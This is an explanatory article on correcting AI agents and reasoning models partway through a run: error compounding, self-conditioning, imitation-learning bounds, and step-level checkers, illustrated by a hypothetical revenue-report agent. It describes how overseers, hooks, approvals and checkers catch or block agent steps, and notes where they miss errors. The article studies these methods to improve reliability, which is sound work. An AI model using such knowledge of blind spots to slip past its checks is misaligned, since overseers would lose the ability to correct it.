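# Correcting an automated decision sequence partway through

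## What it means to correct a run before it ends

Many automated systems reach a result through a sequence of steps, each using what the earlier ones produced. A reasoning model, which is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, does this in text. A software agent runs commands and uses their output, and a robot moves and senses. An early error can therefore lead to a wrong result even if every later step is sensible. Correcting a run before it ends means changing its course partway through, so that the remaining steps build on correct information.

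A run is one attempt at one task. A step is a unit of the run that later units build on, such as a line of reasoning, a tool call or a physical action. The trajectory is the whole sequence of steps, together with what the system observed after each. The policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that picks the next step based on what has happened so far. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) treat each line of a written solution as a step, and the language model as a policy that maps the problem and the lines so far to the next line. The boundaries between steps are partly a matter of choice. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe methods that score every fragment of text, methods that merge neighbouring lines, and one that divides the text according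 to the model's confidence. This choice affects correction because a checker can locate an error only to within the units it scores.

An error is an incorrect state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is a departure from what the user required. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from older work on reliable computing. Mid-run correction happens after an error occurs and before the task fails. It may come from an intervention, which is any outside act that changes a run before it ends, whether a message, a stop, an edit or a return to an earlier step. It may also come from self-correction, in which a model finds and repairs its own error with no new information from outside.

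### How text generation carries a mistake forward

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The system then picks the most probable token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the calculation. *AdaSD* (2025), a paper on faster text generation, uses the usual notation p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) for the distribution of the token at position t. Generation stops when the model produces a special end marker.

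The text that a model reads before producing its next output is its context. The context includes the model's own earlier output, and a false sentence in it looks just like a true one. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) uses an algebra problem that shows how one small error can make the final answer wrong. The denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, the fraction equals 2/5, and the task is to find the numerator x. The correct working is 5x = 2(3x − 7), then 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14. Suppose a model multiplies out wrongly and writes 5x = 6x − 7. Even if it makes no further mistakes, its answer will be 7.

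*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) says that each token, once chosen, conditions every later choice, and that the model cannot itself roll back an early error. This is true of the text but too strong as a description of reasoning, because a model can write two lines later that it multiplied wrongly and continue from there. The wrong line still stays in the context, where it can cause further errors even apart from the false premise it supplies. Researchers call this self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more errors when its context contains its earlier ones. A reasoning trace, the text that a reasoning model writes before its final answer, can run to many pages, so an early error can affect a lot of later text.

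### The agent loop

An agent adds tools to this process. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, a software agent from OpenAI. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it a prompt. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message without a tool call. Each new prompt begins with the entire previous prompt, unchanged, and also includes the model's reasoning from the previous round. A conclusion the model reached while choosing one command is therefore part of its input when it chooses the next.

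*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the pattern of interleaving written thoughts with actions and observations. The context at time t is cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), where each o is an observation and each a is an action, and the policy is π(aₜ | cₜ). In this scheme, a thought is an action that changes the context but not the outside world, so a wrong thought is easy to correct until the agent acts on it.

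When the context nears the model's limit, the harness replaces the older parts with a summary. Specific instructions from early in the conversation may then disappear, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a guide for developers who build on the software agent Claude Code. A summary could also keep a mistaken conclusion and drop the evidence against it.

Mistakes can enter at any point in the cycle. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent whose shell command fails for lack of permission. The agent misses the error signal, assumes the command worked, and issues further commands that depend on a change that never took place.

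### A running example

In a hypothetical case, an analyst asks a software agent to find out why the March revenue report is 8% too low and to correct it. The company's payment ledger shows €10.0 million, but the report shows €9.2 million because the overnight import skipped a file of orders worth €0.8 million.

| Step | What the agent does | Where a correction could enter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens the report's code, which converts orders in pounds to euros and then adds up all orders. | The analyst could mention that the import has been unreliable lately. |
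| 2 | Runs the report and compares it with the ledger: €9.2 million against €10.0 million. | There is no error yet. This is the last sound state, and the natural place to return to. |
| 3 | Reads the overnight log, which holds two warnings: the exchange rates were a day old, and the import skipped a file. Takes the first to mean that conversion failed, passes over the second, and writes down currency conversion as the cause. | A second reader of the log could challenge the conclusion. Nothing outside the context has changed. |
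| 4 | Opens the conversion code and searches it for a fault. | Arithmetic rules the theory out: the orders in pounds are worth only €0.5 million, less than the gap. |
| 5 | Edits the code, which now applies the exchange rate of 1.2 twice. | A test, or a person who has to approve edits, could stop the change. |
| 6 | Reruns the report. The total rises to €9.3 million, and the agent takes the smaller gap as confirmation. | A count of orders in the report against orders in the ledger would expose the missing file. |
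| 7 | Writes the new figures to the finance team's shared database. | A required approval could block the write. After it, someone has to repair the database too. |
| 8 | Answers that currency conversion caused the shortfall, and puts the remaining 7% down to late payments. | The analyst can reject the answer, but the run is over. |

If currency conversion were the cause, it would be right to open the conversion code and to rerun the report after a change, so a reviewer who looked only at step 4 might well approve it. Step 6 is especially misleading because the agent did test its work, and the total moved in the hoped-for direction for a reason unrelated to the fault. A correction also takes more work the later it comes. After step 3, a single sentence would be enough. After step 5, somebody must also restore the code, and after step 7, other people may already be using the false figures.

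Duan and colleagues mark three points in an error's course, which are its onset, the agent's recognition of it, and the recovery. In the revenue case, the error begins at step 3, and the agent neither recognises it nor recovers. In a flight search they describe, the agent selects the browser's address bar by mistake at step 3 instead of the departure field, and types an airport code there at step 4. It recognises the problem at step 5, and at step 8 it reopens the airline's site and resumes the search. An agent can also recover without visibly recognising the error, as when it keeps switching between two product pages but eventually picks the product that meets the requirements. Duan and colleagues call both kinds of recovery self-recovery, which is broader than self-correction because the agent may draw on new observations from its environment.

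### Open loop and closed loop

Control engineering, the study of how to keep machines and processes on course, has long distinguished closed-loop systems, which react to their results, from open-loop systems, which do not. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, the online companion to a textbook on the subject, defines a system as closed-loop if its parts influence each other in a cycle, and open-loop if something breaks that cycle. A boiler on a timer is open-loop because it heats for an hour whatever the temperature of the house. A thermostat closes the loop by measuring the temperature and switching the boiler on or off accordingly.

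A model that writes a reasoning trace without tools runs open-loop with respect to the world, because its later text depends on its earlier text and no measurement arrives that could contradict either. An agent closes a loop each time it reads a tool's output, but that loop covers only what the agent chooses to measure. In the revenue case, the agent watched the total and never counted the orders. A test suite, a second model or a person watching the run closes another loop around the agent, with a different view of the run.

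Adding feedback can make a system unstable, as FBSwiki notes, and it can feed sensor noise into the system's behaviour. Similarly, a checker that raises false alarms can push an agent's sound run off course. *AgentTether* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for repairing agent runs, treats this as a design problem in its own right, because an overseer that steps in too often can derail the task, block legitimate exploration, or keep correcting after the agent has already fixed the problem.

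### Correcting this run and correcting future runs

Suppose the analyst interrupts at step 4 and writes that the import skipped a file. That changes the context of this run but not the model, so the same agent may misread a similar log in the same way tomorrow. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, Claude Code sessions start without the conversation history of earlier ones. The user's file of standing instructions and the notes that the agent saves as it works do carry over.

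Some corrections fall between a single message and a permanent change to the model. The system that Zhao and colleagues built diagnoses a run after it fails and places guidance at the start of the next attempt at the same task. It can also intervene during that next attempt. *Sentry* (2026) describes a system that intervenes in the current run, saves lessons from successful repairs in an external store, and retrieves them when a later task goes wrong in a similar way. Training goes further by changing the model's parameters, which changes its policy in every future run.

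Correcting the current run and preventing similar mistakes in later runs call for different messages. "The import skipped a file" is enough to correct the current run, but it will be useless next month. "Account for every warning in a log before naming a cause" might prevent many related mistakes, but an agent that has already decided currency conversion is the cause could read it and carry on.

### Feedback on the result and feedback on a step

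A corrector also has to know whether its feedback is about the final answer or about a single step. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the difference in terms of reward, the number that a learning system tries to increase. An outcome reward is 1 if a verifier accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise, whereas a process reward adds up a separate score for each step, computed from the reasoning up to that point. Feedback on the final answer is easy to get wherever a machine can check answers, but it arrives late. Lightman and colleagues point out that when a solution is wrong, both kinds of feedback show that there is at least one mistake, but only step feedback shows where it is.

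In the revenue case, "the report is still 7% low" is feedback on a result. The agent can accept it as true and still believe it has found one of several currency faults. Feedback on a step, such as "the log does not support the conclusion at step 3", identifies what the agent should abandon. Feedback on results can also miss a false fix. The agent could have made the report match the ledger by multiplying every order by a constant, and the report would have passed a check on the total.

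Judging a step is difficult because a label can mean different things. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to find the first major mistake, defined as a step that contains incorrect information or has to be undone before a correct solution is possible. They then labelled that step and all later ones incorrect, since the label records whether the steps so far are right. Under this rule, step 4 of the revenue run is incorrect, although opening a file is harmless in itself. Liu and colleagues distinguish two other meanings, which are whether the step is correct on its own and how much it contributes to reaching a right final answer. These can differ, since a line of reasoning can be true without helping to reach the answer.

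A critic is a model that judges another model's work or predicts whether that model's run will fail. A process reward model is a critic trained to score each step, not only the final answer. High scores from two critics may therefore mean different things, so anyone building a corrector on top of a critic needs to know what its training labels represent.

### The jobs in order

The live part of the system Zhao and colleagues describe has three steps, in this order: check, decide, inject. A fuller account would list five jobs, each of which can fail while the others succeed.

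1. Notice the error. Duan and colleagues write a detector as a function that takes the goal and the trajectory so far and returns 1 or 0, an alarm or none. A test, a fixed rule, a critic, a person or the agent itself can play this part. In the revenue run an alarm at step 3 is worth far more than one at step 7.

2. Decide whether to step in. The agent may be about to recover unaided, so an alarm opens a choice between waiting and intervening, and the corrector can revisit that choice as the run goes on. Three rates describe what is at stake. The baseline failure rate, p, is the share of tasks that fail when nobody intervenes. The recovery rate, r, is the share of those failing tasks that succeed once intervention is switched on. The disruption rate, d, concerns the tasks that succeed alone, and is the share of them that fail once intervention is switched on.

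3. Choose where to resume. The run can continue from where it stands, with a correction added, or go back. Going back to the end of step 2 keeps steps 1 and 2 as the prefix, the part of a trajectory that survives when the system discards the rest and generates it again. A rollback returns the run, and where possible its environment, to an earlier state. "Where possible" is a real limit. Claude Code takes a snapshot of a file before editing it, but its checkpoints do not cover actions on remote systems such as databases, as Anthropic states. They could undo the edit at step 5 and would leave the false figures from step 7 in place.

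4. Deliver the correction. The analyst can stop Claude Code outright, or type a message that the agent receives once its current tool calls finish. Developers can also install hooks, small programs that run at fixed points in the loop. A hook can block a tool call before it runs, and the model then receives a rejection message where it would have received the result. Yao and colleagues let a person edit the agent's written thoughts directly. The choice of channel decides what remains in the context. An edit removes the false conclusion, while an added message leaves it standing next to its refutation. Cost plays a part as well: when settings change in mid-conversation, Codex where possible appends a message and leaves the earlier text untouched, because, as Bolin explains, the system can reuse past computation only if the new prompt begins exactly like the old one.

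5. Check that the agent used the correction. An agent can acknowledge a message and go on as before, or act on half of it. The analyst's agent might rerun the import and forget to take the double conversion out of the code, which would push the total above the ledger's. In a banking task that Zhao and colleagues use as an illustration, an agent must deposit a 25-dollar check before it closes a customer's account. The deposit fails because the agent leaves out the amount. Left to repair itself, the agent blames the account information and sends the same faulty request again. A human operator supplies the missing amount, and then holds back the closure until the deposit has gone through.

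## How one wrong step spreads to later ones

The potential benefit of correction depends on how fast a system's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and on how much of that fall comes from errors that cause other errors. Most estimates start from a formula that doesn't account for repair.

### The compounding formula

Suppose a task takes t steps, each step has the same chance q of being right whatever happened before it, and one wrong step ruins the result. All t steps must then be right, so the task succeeds with probability qᵗ. With q = 0.99, a ten-step task succeeds about 90% of the time and a hundred-step task about 37% of the time.

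The horizon H is the number of steps at which the chance of success has fallen to a chosen level s. Setting qᴴ = s and taking logarithms gives H ln(q) = ln(s), and therefore

H = ln(s) / ln(q).

For s = 0.5, a system that gets 99% of its steps right has a horizon of −0.6931 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps. Raising s to 0.9 shortens these horizons to about 10 and 105 steps. When q is close to 1, ln(q) is close to −(1 − q), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer.

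In 2023 the computer scientist Yann LeCun used this arithmetic to argue that models which generate text token by token must fail on long outputs. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) draws the opposite lesson, that a gain from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial on a test of single steps but multiplies the length of feasible tasks by ten. Both arguments depend on accuracy staying constant and every error being fatal. The paper adopts these assumptions only to illustrate its point, and its own experiments contradict the assumption of constant accuracy.

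### Whether the risk changes along the way

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the formula to real agents, replacing steps with minutes of human working time. He used data from METR, a research organisation that had timed people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and then run agents on them. If an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute's worth of work, it has a half-life, and its 80% horizon (the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time) should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.32, times its 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. However, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper, reports that across models the 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, while a constant risk predicts about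 three times.

Ord later changed his mind in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), where he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted curves in which the hazard could rise or fall over time. The hazard is the risk that a run that has not yet failed will fail next. For every model, the best-fitting curve had a falling hazard. If this held for single runs, a supervisor could relax once an agent had got through the early part of a task.

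Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when a success curve falls gently enough, a falling, constant or rising risk of failure within each task can produce exactly the same curve. The curve alone therefore can't show how risk changes during a task. Suppose half the tasks in a test suite carry a 5% risk of failure at every step and the other half carry a 0.1% risk. The average risk at the first step is 2.55%. After 50 steps, most runs on the hard tasks have failed and nearly all the remaining runs are on easy ones, so the average risk has dropped to about 0.5% even though no task has become safer. Anyone who wants to know when an agent most needs watching has to record which steps fail, not just a score for each finished task.

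### A few decisive steps

The formula also treats all steps as equally risky. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that this is wrong for text, since most tokens follow almost automatically from grammar and the words just before them. They divide a text of n tokens into k key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge, and the rest, and replace qⁿ with

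P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates of the two groups. They cite a measurement that puts key tokens at about 9% of natural text. The difference is large. With a 1% error rate on each of 1,000 tokens, the chance of an error-free text is 0.004%, but if only 90 tokens carry that risk and the others carry none, it is about 40%. An error on a key token also behaves differently from a slip of grammar, because the text after it stays consistent with the wrong commitment and reads fluently.

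Arbuzov and colleagues also suggest that k grows more slowly than n, or stops growing, so that long outputs lose little or no reliability. Their evidence is thin. If key tokens stay at 9% of a text, k grows in proportion to n, and reliability still decays exponentially, only more slowly. They present the model as a synthesis of other people's findings and don't fit a curve to data. The model also concerns tokens, whereas a corrector usually works on steps.

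Some tasks go wrong gradually, with no decisive moment. In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) study repetitive work such as long arithmetic and attribute wrong outputs to small errors that add up until they cross a threshold. The errors occur in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier text. A formula with two parameters, roughly a noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens, matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations.

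Agent work looks more uneven. Wang and colleagues classified the failures in more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. As tasks grew longer, faulty plans and forgotten instructions became the main kinds of failure. With a faulty plan, as in step 3 of the revenue run, the agent makes one wrong decision and then carries it out correctly for a long time. Wang and colleagues labeled failures by kind but not by position, so we can't tell from the labels how many steps in a typical run are decisive.

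### Allowing for repair

A system that can notice and undo its errors needs a different calculation. Let a run be in one of two states, correct or incorrect. At each step, a correct run goes wrong with probability e, and an incorrect run returns to a correct state with probability v. If cₜ is the probability that the run is in a correct state after t steps, then

cₜ₊₁ = (1 − e)cₜ + v(1 − cₜ).

In the long run, the flow out of the correct state equals the flow back into it, so e·c = v(1 − c), which gives c = v / (v + e). With an error rate e of 0.02 and a repair rate v of 0.2, c is 0.2/0.22, or about 91%. For a run that starts out correct, the chance of being in the correct state falls to within one percentage point of this level in ten steps, and further steps barely change it. The chance that the same system takes 100 steps without an error is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%.

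The 91% is the share of steps at which the run is in a correct state. It is also the chance of a correct final answer if the answer depends only on the state at the end, as is nearly true of a draft that its author can revise until the deadline. The 13% is the chance that nothing went wrong at any step, and it is the relevant figure when every step has a lasting effect. Most agent tasks fall between these two cases. If each step in an incorrect state carries a 5% chance of an irreversible act, such as sending false figures to a customer, about 30% of the 100-step runs will include at least one such act, even though a typical spell in the incorrect state lasts only four or five steps.

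In the same calculation, either halving the error rate e to 0.01 or doubling the repair rate v to 0.4 raises the long-run share of correct steps from 91% to 95%. But only halving the error rate improves the chance of a faultless run, from 13% to 37%. A corrector that acts after the fact raises v without changing e, so it is most useful where mistakes are easy to undo.

People may sustain their performance on long tasks partly by correcting their mistakes. In METR's data, human testers had about a 50% success rate on tasks that took an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had stayed constant throughout a task, their success rate would have fallen to 6% at twelve hours, but Ord notes that it was still above 20%. He suggests that they may have been better at correcting earlier failures, but adds that a mixture of stronger and weaker testers would produce the same pattern.

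Assuming a constant repair rate is optimistic, because in the revenue run the agent is less likely to reconsider after the false confirmation at step 6 than it was at step 3.

### Straying into unfamiliar states

The only loss from the errors discussed so far is the time until they are repaired. In imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy an expert's recorded behaviour, an error can have a worse effect, because it can take the learner into a state where it has never been trained to act. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats each recorded moment as a separate example of what the expert did in a given state. The recordings contain only states that the expert reached. If a careful driver never drifts onto the verge, for example, the recordings used to train a car contain no examples of steering back onto the road.

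In 2010, Stéphane Ross and Andrew Bagnell derived a limit on how much worse a learner can do than the expert it imitates when one error leads to others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the result. Suppose the learner has an error rate of ε in states that the expert visits, the task has T steps, and each step carries a penalty of at most 1. At each step, the learner has a chance of about ε of leaving the expert's path, after which it may do everything wrong until the end, for a penalty of up to T. Its total penalty can therefore exceed the expert's by at most T × ε × T, or T²ε, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the excess.

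Ross and colleagues cite a sequence-prediction example by Matti Kääriäinen in which the damage really does grow this way for small ε. The expected number of mistakes is

T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/(4ε) + 1/2.

The two-state chain gives exactly this formula when repair is as rare as error (v = e = ε). In that case, the learner gets back on course only by accident. The table compares this case with a system that has the same error rate but repairs a fifth of its errors at each step.

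| Steps (T), with ε = 0.001 | Expected wrong steps, repair rate 0.2 | Expected wrong steps, repair rate 0.001 | Upper bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 4.7 | 10 |
| 200 | 1.0 | 17.7 | 40 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 62.5 | 160 |

When mistakes can be reliably repaired, the damage grows in proportion to the length of the task. Ross and colleagues prove a general version of this for a task of T steps. If the learner's error rate is ε in the states it reaches itself, and one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert could recover within a few steps, u is small. The learner has to train on the states it reaches to achieve a low error rate in them, and the paper introduces a method called DAgger for this purpose.

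For more than a decade this was the standard argument against learning from recordings alone. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is avoidable under certain conditions. The set of policies that the learner chooses from must include the expert's own. The expert must always do the same thing in the same state. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do, so that the set of candidate policies does not grow with the task. Finally, training must minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner according to how little probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models already train on this loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall in reward is then at most

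8R · ln(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the largest total reward a run can earn, |Π| the number of candidate policies and n the number of recorded runs. The number of steps does not appear. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, R equals the number of steps and the loss grows linearly.

The proof by Foster and colleagues considers whole runs instead of single steps. Learner and expert pass through the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere in a run is the same whichever of them is in control. A bound on that chance for the expert's runs therefore also holds for the learner's, with no extra term for unfamiliar states. This is consistent with the older theorem, which takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues start instead from a given number of demonstrations and show that the chance of any error in a run need not rise with its length.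 In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make the imitator worse relative to the expert.

Quadratic growth returns, however, when each step has its own parameters and earns a reward. The number of demonstrations needed also grows quadratically when the expert acts partly at random and each step earns a reward. Human-written text is closer to this second case, since two competent writers will continue the same paragraph differently. If only the final answer counts, the guarantee remains independent of length even with a partly random expert. The condition that the learner could in principle match its expert is harder to meet, because a person who writes down a solution has often used information they did not include.

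### Models that read their own mistakes

When a language model's context is full of its own errors, the model is in an unfamiliar state. It can still read the task, but the context also contains a pattern of wrong answers that it could continue. Sinha and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the effect of this pattern separately from the other difficulties of long tasks.

In one experiment, the model's task is to keep a running sum. It receives a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one or more words, looks up their values, adds them to its previous total and reports the new one. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. The main measure, turn accuracy, measures only whether the model updated its previous total correctly. If the true total is 46 and the model has written 47, then adding −19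 to reach 28 counts as a correct turn, so an earlier error does not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving them one word per turn and allowing no written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having every total correct fell below 50% within 15 turns. By the compounding formula, a 15-step horizon corresponds to about 95.5% accuracy per step. The model started well above that, so its accuracy per turn was falling as the run went on. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up words or only added pairs of numbers, so the difficulty lay in combining the two while keeping track of the total.

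The growing context alone might have confused the models, or their own earlier errors might have made new ones more likely. To separate these explanations, the experimenters replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, containing a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any loss of accuracy since the first turn had to come from the length of the context. Any further loss as the share of errors rose, with the length unchanged, had to come from the errors.

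Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when the history contained no errors, and it fell further with each increase in the share of errors. This second decline is self-conditioning. Larger models handled long histories better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history. Their size did not protect them in the same way when the history contained errors. Sinha and colleagues suspect that self-conditioning comes from the ability to learn from examples in a prompt, since a model that is good at continuing patterns will also continue a pattern of mistakes.

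With thinking switched on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong totals as after a correct one. One possible reason is that reinforcement learning had trained them to reach right answers instead of likely continuations. Another is that the system deleted their reasoning after each turn, and their reasoning traces did not refer back to earlier totals. Gemma3 models that were asked to think step by step, with their written reasoning included in the history, still did worse when that history contained errors.

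Other remedies had mixed results. Showing the model only its most recent turns helped a good deal, but this works only when the task does not depend on anything older. Telling the models to recheck their previous total helped Gemma3 until the extra text filled its context. It did almost nothing for the Qwen3 reasoning models, which sometimes made arithmetic errors during the recheck. Taking a majority vote over several answers helped only slightly.

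Sinha and colleagues looked for a similar effect in agents by reviewing annotated failures from three benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require web research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text simulation) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are loose because the search picked out runs in which an agent kept repeating a mistake. An agent may do that because it has seen itself err before, which is self-conditioning, or because it still holds the false belief behind the first error. Unlike the running-sum task, the benchmarks don't distinguish between these causes.

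### Newer models and richer errors

Work from 2026 confirms that errors in the context do harm, and limits the claim that thinking cures the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested seven open-weight models on difficult multiple-choice science questions after earlier turns in which the user or the model had given wrong answers. The models often repeated those answers, and did so more as the number of mistaken turns rose. They also became more confident. The planted answers were chosen at random from the available options, so the models were not just returning to answers they already favoured.

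Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave eleven reasoning models one or two incorrect worked solutions to a problem and told them to check each before writing a new solution. Most open-weight models lost about 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. Qwen3-32B belongs to the family that had ignored its wrong totals in the running-sum task, but on ten selected problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school competition, its accuracy fell from 65% to 41% with one incorrect solution and to 30% with two. The strongest models lost much less, with GPT-5 dropping at most about six points across four such competitions and Gemini 3 Pro about four.

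The two findings are compatible because the errors were of different kinds. A model can ignore a wrong total if the words it needs are still in the context, but parts of the method in a wrong worked solution may carry over into its next attempt. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in the Game of 24, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to 24 from four given numbers. After reading a wrong draft, models wrote expressions closer in structure to that draft than the ones they wrote without it. The drafts came from a fixed group of models, so models were not always reading their own work, as strict self-conditioning would require. Still, an agent's own earlier reasoning is more like a worked draft than a bare total.

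A model can make more mistakes on a step when the task is longer, even when every earlier answer is correct. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, chains of calculations in which each result feeds the next, and compared the same 24 opening steps in tasks of 24 and 48 steps. In the first experiment, the model got those steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short task and 573 of 800 runs of the long one. In a later experiment, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued to step 48. These rates count only runs whose earlier answers were all correct, so earlier wrong answers cannot explain the difference. Most of the difference appeared with the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although these added only 144 tokens. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop in accuracy on the first 48 steps of a 96-step task.

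Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the true result of step 24. The failure rate for each block of six steps fell to between 1.4% and 4.6%, about the same as on the first 24 steps of a short task. The experiment cannot show whether the shorter lists or the absence of the earlier reasoning caused the improvement. Either way, the fresh start worked because Zhao already knew the correct value at step 24. In ordinary use, someone or something has to verify that value first.

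## Automated checks that catch a wrong step during the run

An automated checker can verify an intermediate value, such as the one Zhao supplied, or at least flag a wrong step. The table lists five kinds of checker, ordered roughly by how much their alarms should be trusted. The order is not fixed, since strong general critics now beat process reward models on hard problems.

| Checker | What it reads | When it fires | Main cost | What it tends to miss |
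|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic test | A claim or result that a program can evaluate | The claim fails the test | Writing the test | Anything outside the tested property, such as a false premise |
| Process reward model | The task and the steps so far | The score of a step falls below a threshold | Step labels for training, then one model call per step | Errors in work harder than its training data |
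| General critic | The same, plus written instructions | The critic names a step as wrong | A call to a large model, often with long reasoning | Subtle errors, and with weak critics nearly all errors |
| Comparison with past trajectories | The recent steps and the next proposed action | The pattern resembles earlier mistakes | A labelled collection of past runs | Mistakes inside a normal-looking sequence |
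| Activation probe | Numbers inside the working model | The pattern predicts a wrong answer | Access to the model's internals, and labelled runs | Early errors, and errors on new kinds of task |

### Tests with a definite answer

Compilers, type checkers and test suites are deterministic checks, and so is comparing the number of orders in the revenue report with the number in the ledger. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts such checks with learned critics. Its programs compare each operation's output with the type that the operation declares. These checks need no labelled steps, and they establish that a property holds, whereas a critic only predicts it. However, the property can be narrow. The faulty edit at step 5 of the revenue run would pass a type check because converting an amount twice gives the wrong value but doesn't change its type.

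Most reasoning is written in prose, which may need to be translated before a computer can check it, and the translation can be wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a written proof into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. In one of its examples, a step uses the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ. The Lean version cites the corresponding theorem in a form that the installed library does not accept, so the check fails and the sound step is labeled "incorrect".

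### Checking algebra as the model writes it

*Catch It Where It Happens* (Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer, 2026) describes a checker that avoids translation by testing only the equations a model already writes in its working. The checker runs on the CPU while the model keeps generating text on the GPU.

1. Extraction. The model's output arrives in small pieces. After each piece, pattern-matching rules look for newly completed formulas and split a chain such as a = b = c into a = b and b = c. They skip definitions, trivial claims, and equations whose two sides contain different variables. The last rule exists because an equation like x² + 2x + 1 = 0 sets a condition on x and makes no claim about every x.

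2. Numerical check. SymPy, a program for symbolic algebra, puts the same sample numbers into both sides and compares the results. The verdict is that the claim holds, that it fails, that SymPy cannot evaluate it, or that time ran out. Only a failure has consequences.

3. Cut. The system stops the model, keeps the text up to the end of the faulty step and discards whatever came after it. The faulty step itself stays.

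4. Message. The system adds a short passage phrased as the model's own reasoning. It begins "Wait, the line above is not correct", gives the two values that disagree, and ends with a resolve to redo the step. It doesn't supply the right formula. The model then continues from there, with at most three such corrections per problem.

The fraction problem from Lightman and colleagues shows where these rules work and where they fail. If a model writes 2(3x − 7) = 6x − 7, the two sides are −8 and −1 at x = 1, and the system intervenes immediately. But the correct line 5x = 6x − 14 also has x on both sides, so it would apparently get past the filters and be checked. This equation is true only for x = 14. At x = 1 its sides are 5 and −8, so the system would try to correct a valid step. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that a check without context can reject claims that hold only under a problem's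 assumptions.

The test of the method used 2,700 easy to intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics. Each of three open-weight models attempted every problem five times with checking and five times without.

| Model | Correct without checking | Correct with checking | Answers interrupted | Gain on flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% | 10.2 points |
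| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% | 6.4 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% | 6.0 points |

The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 points came with answers 6 to 7% longer. Each check took about 22 to 25 milliseconds. The cuts discarded only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens per answer on average, so nearly all the extra text came from the model reworking its step.

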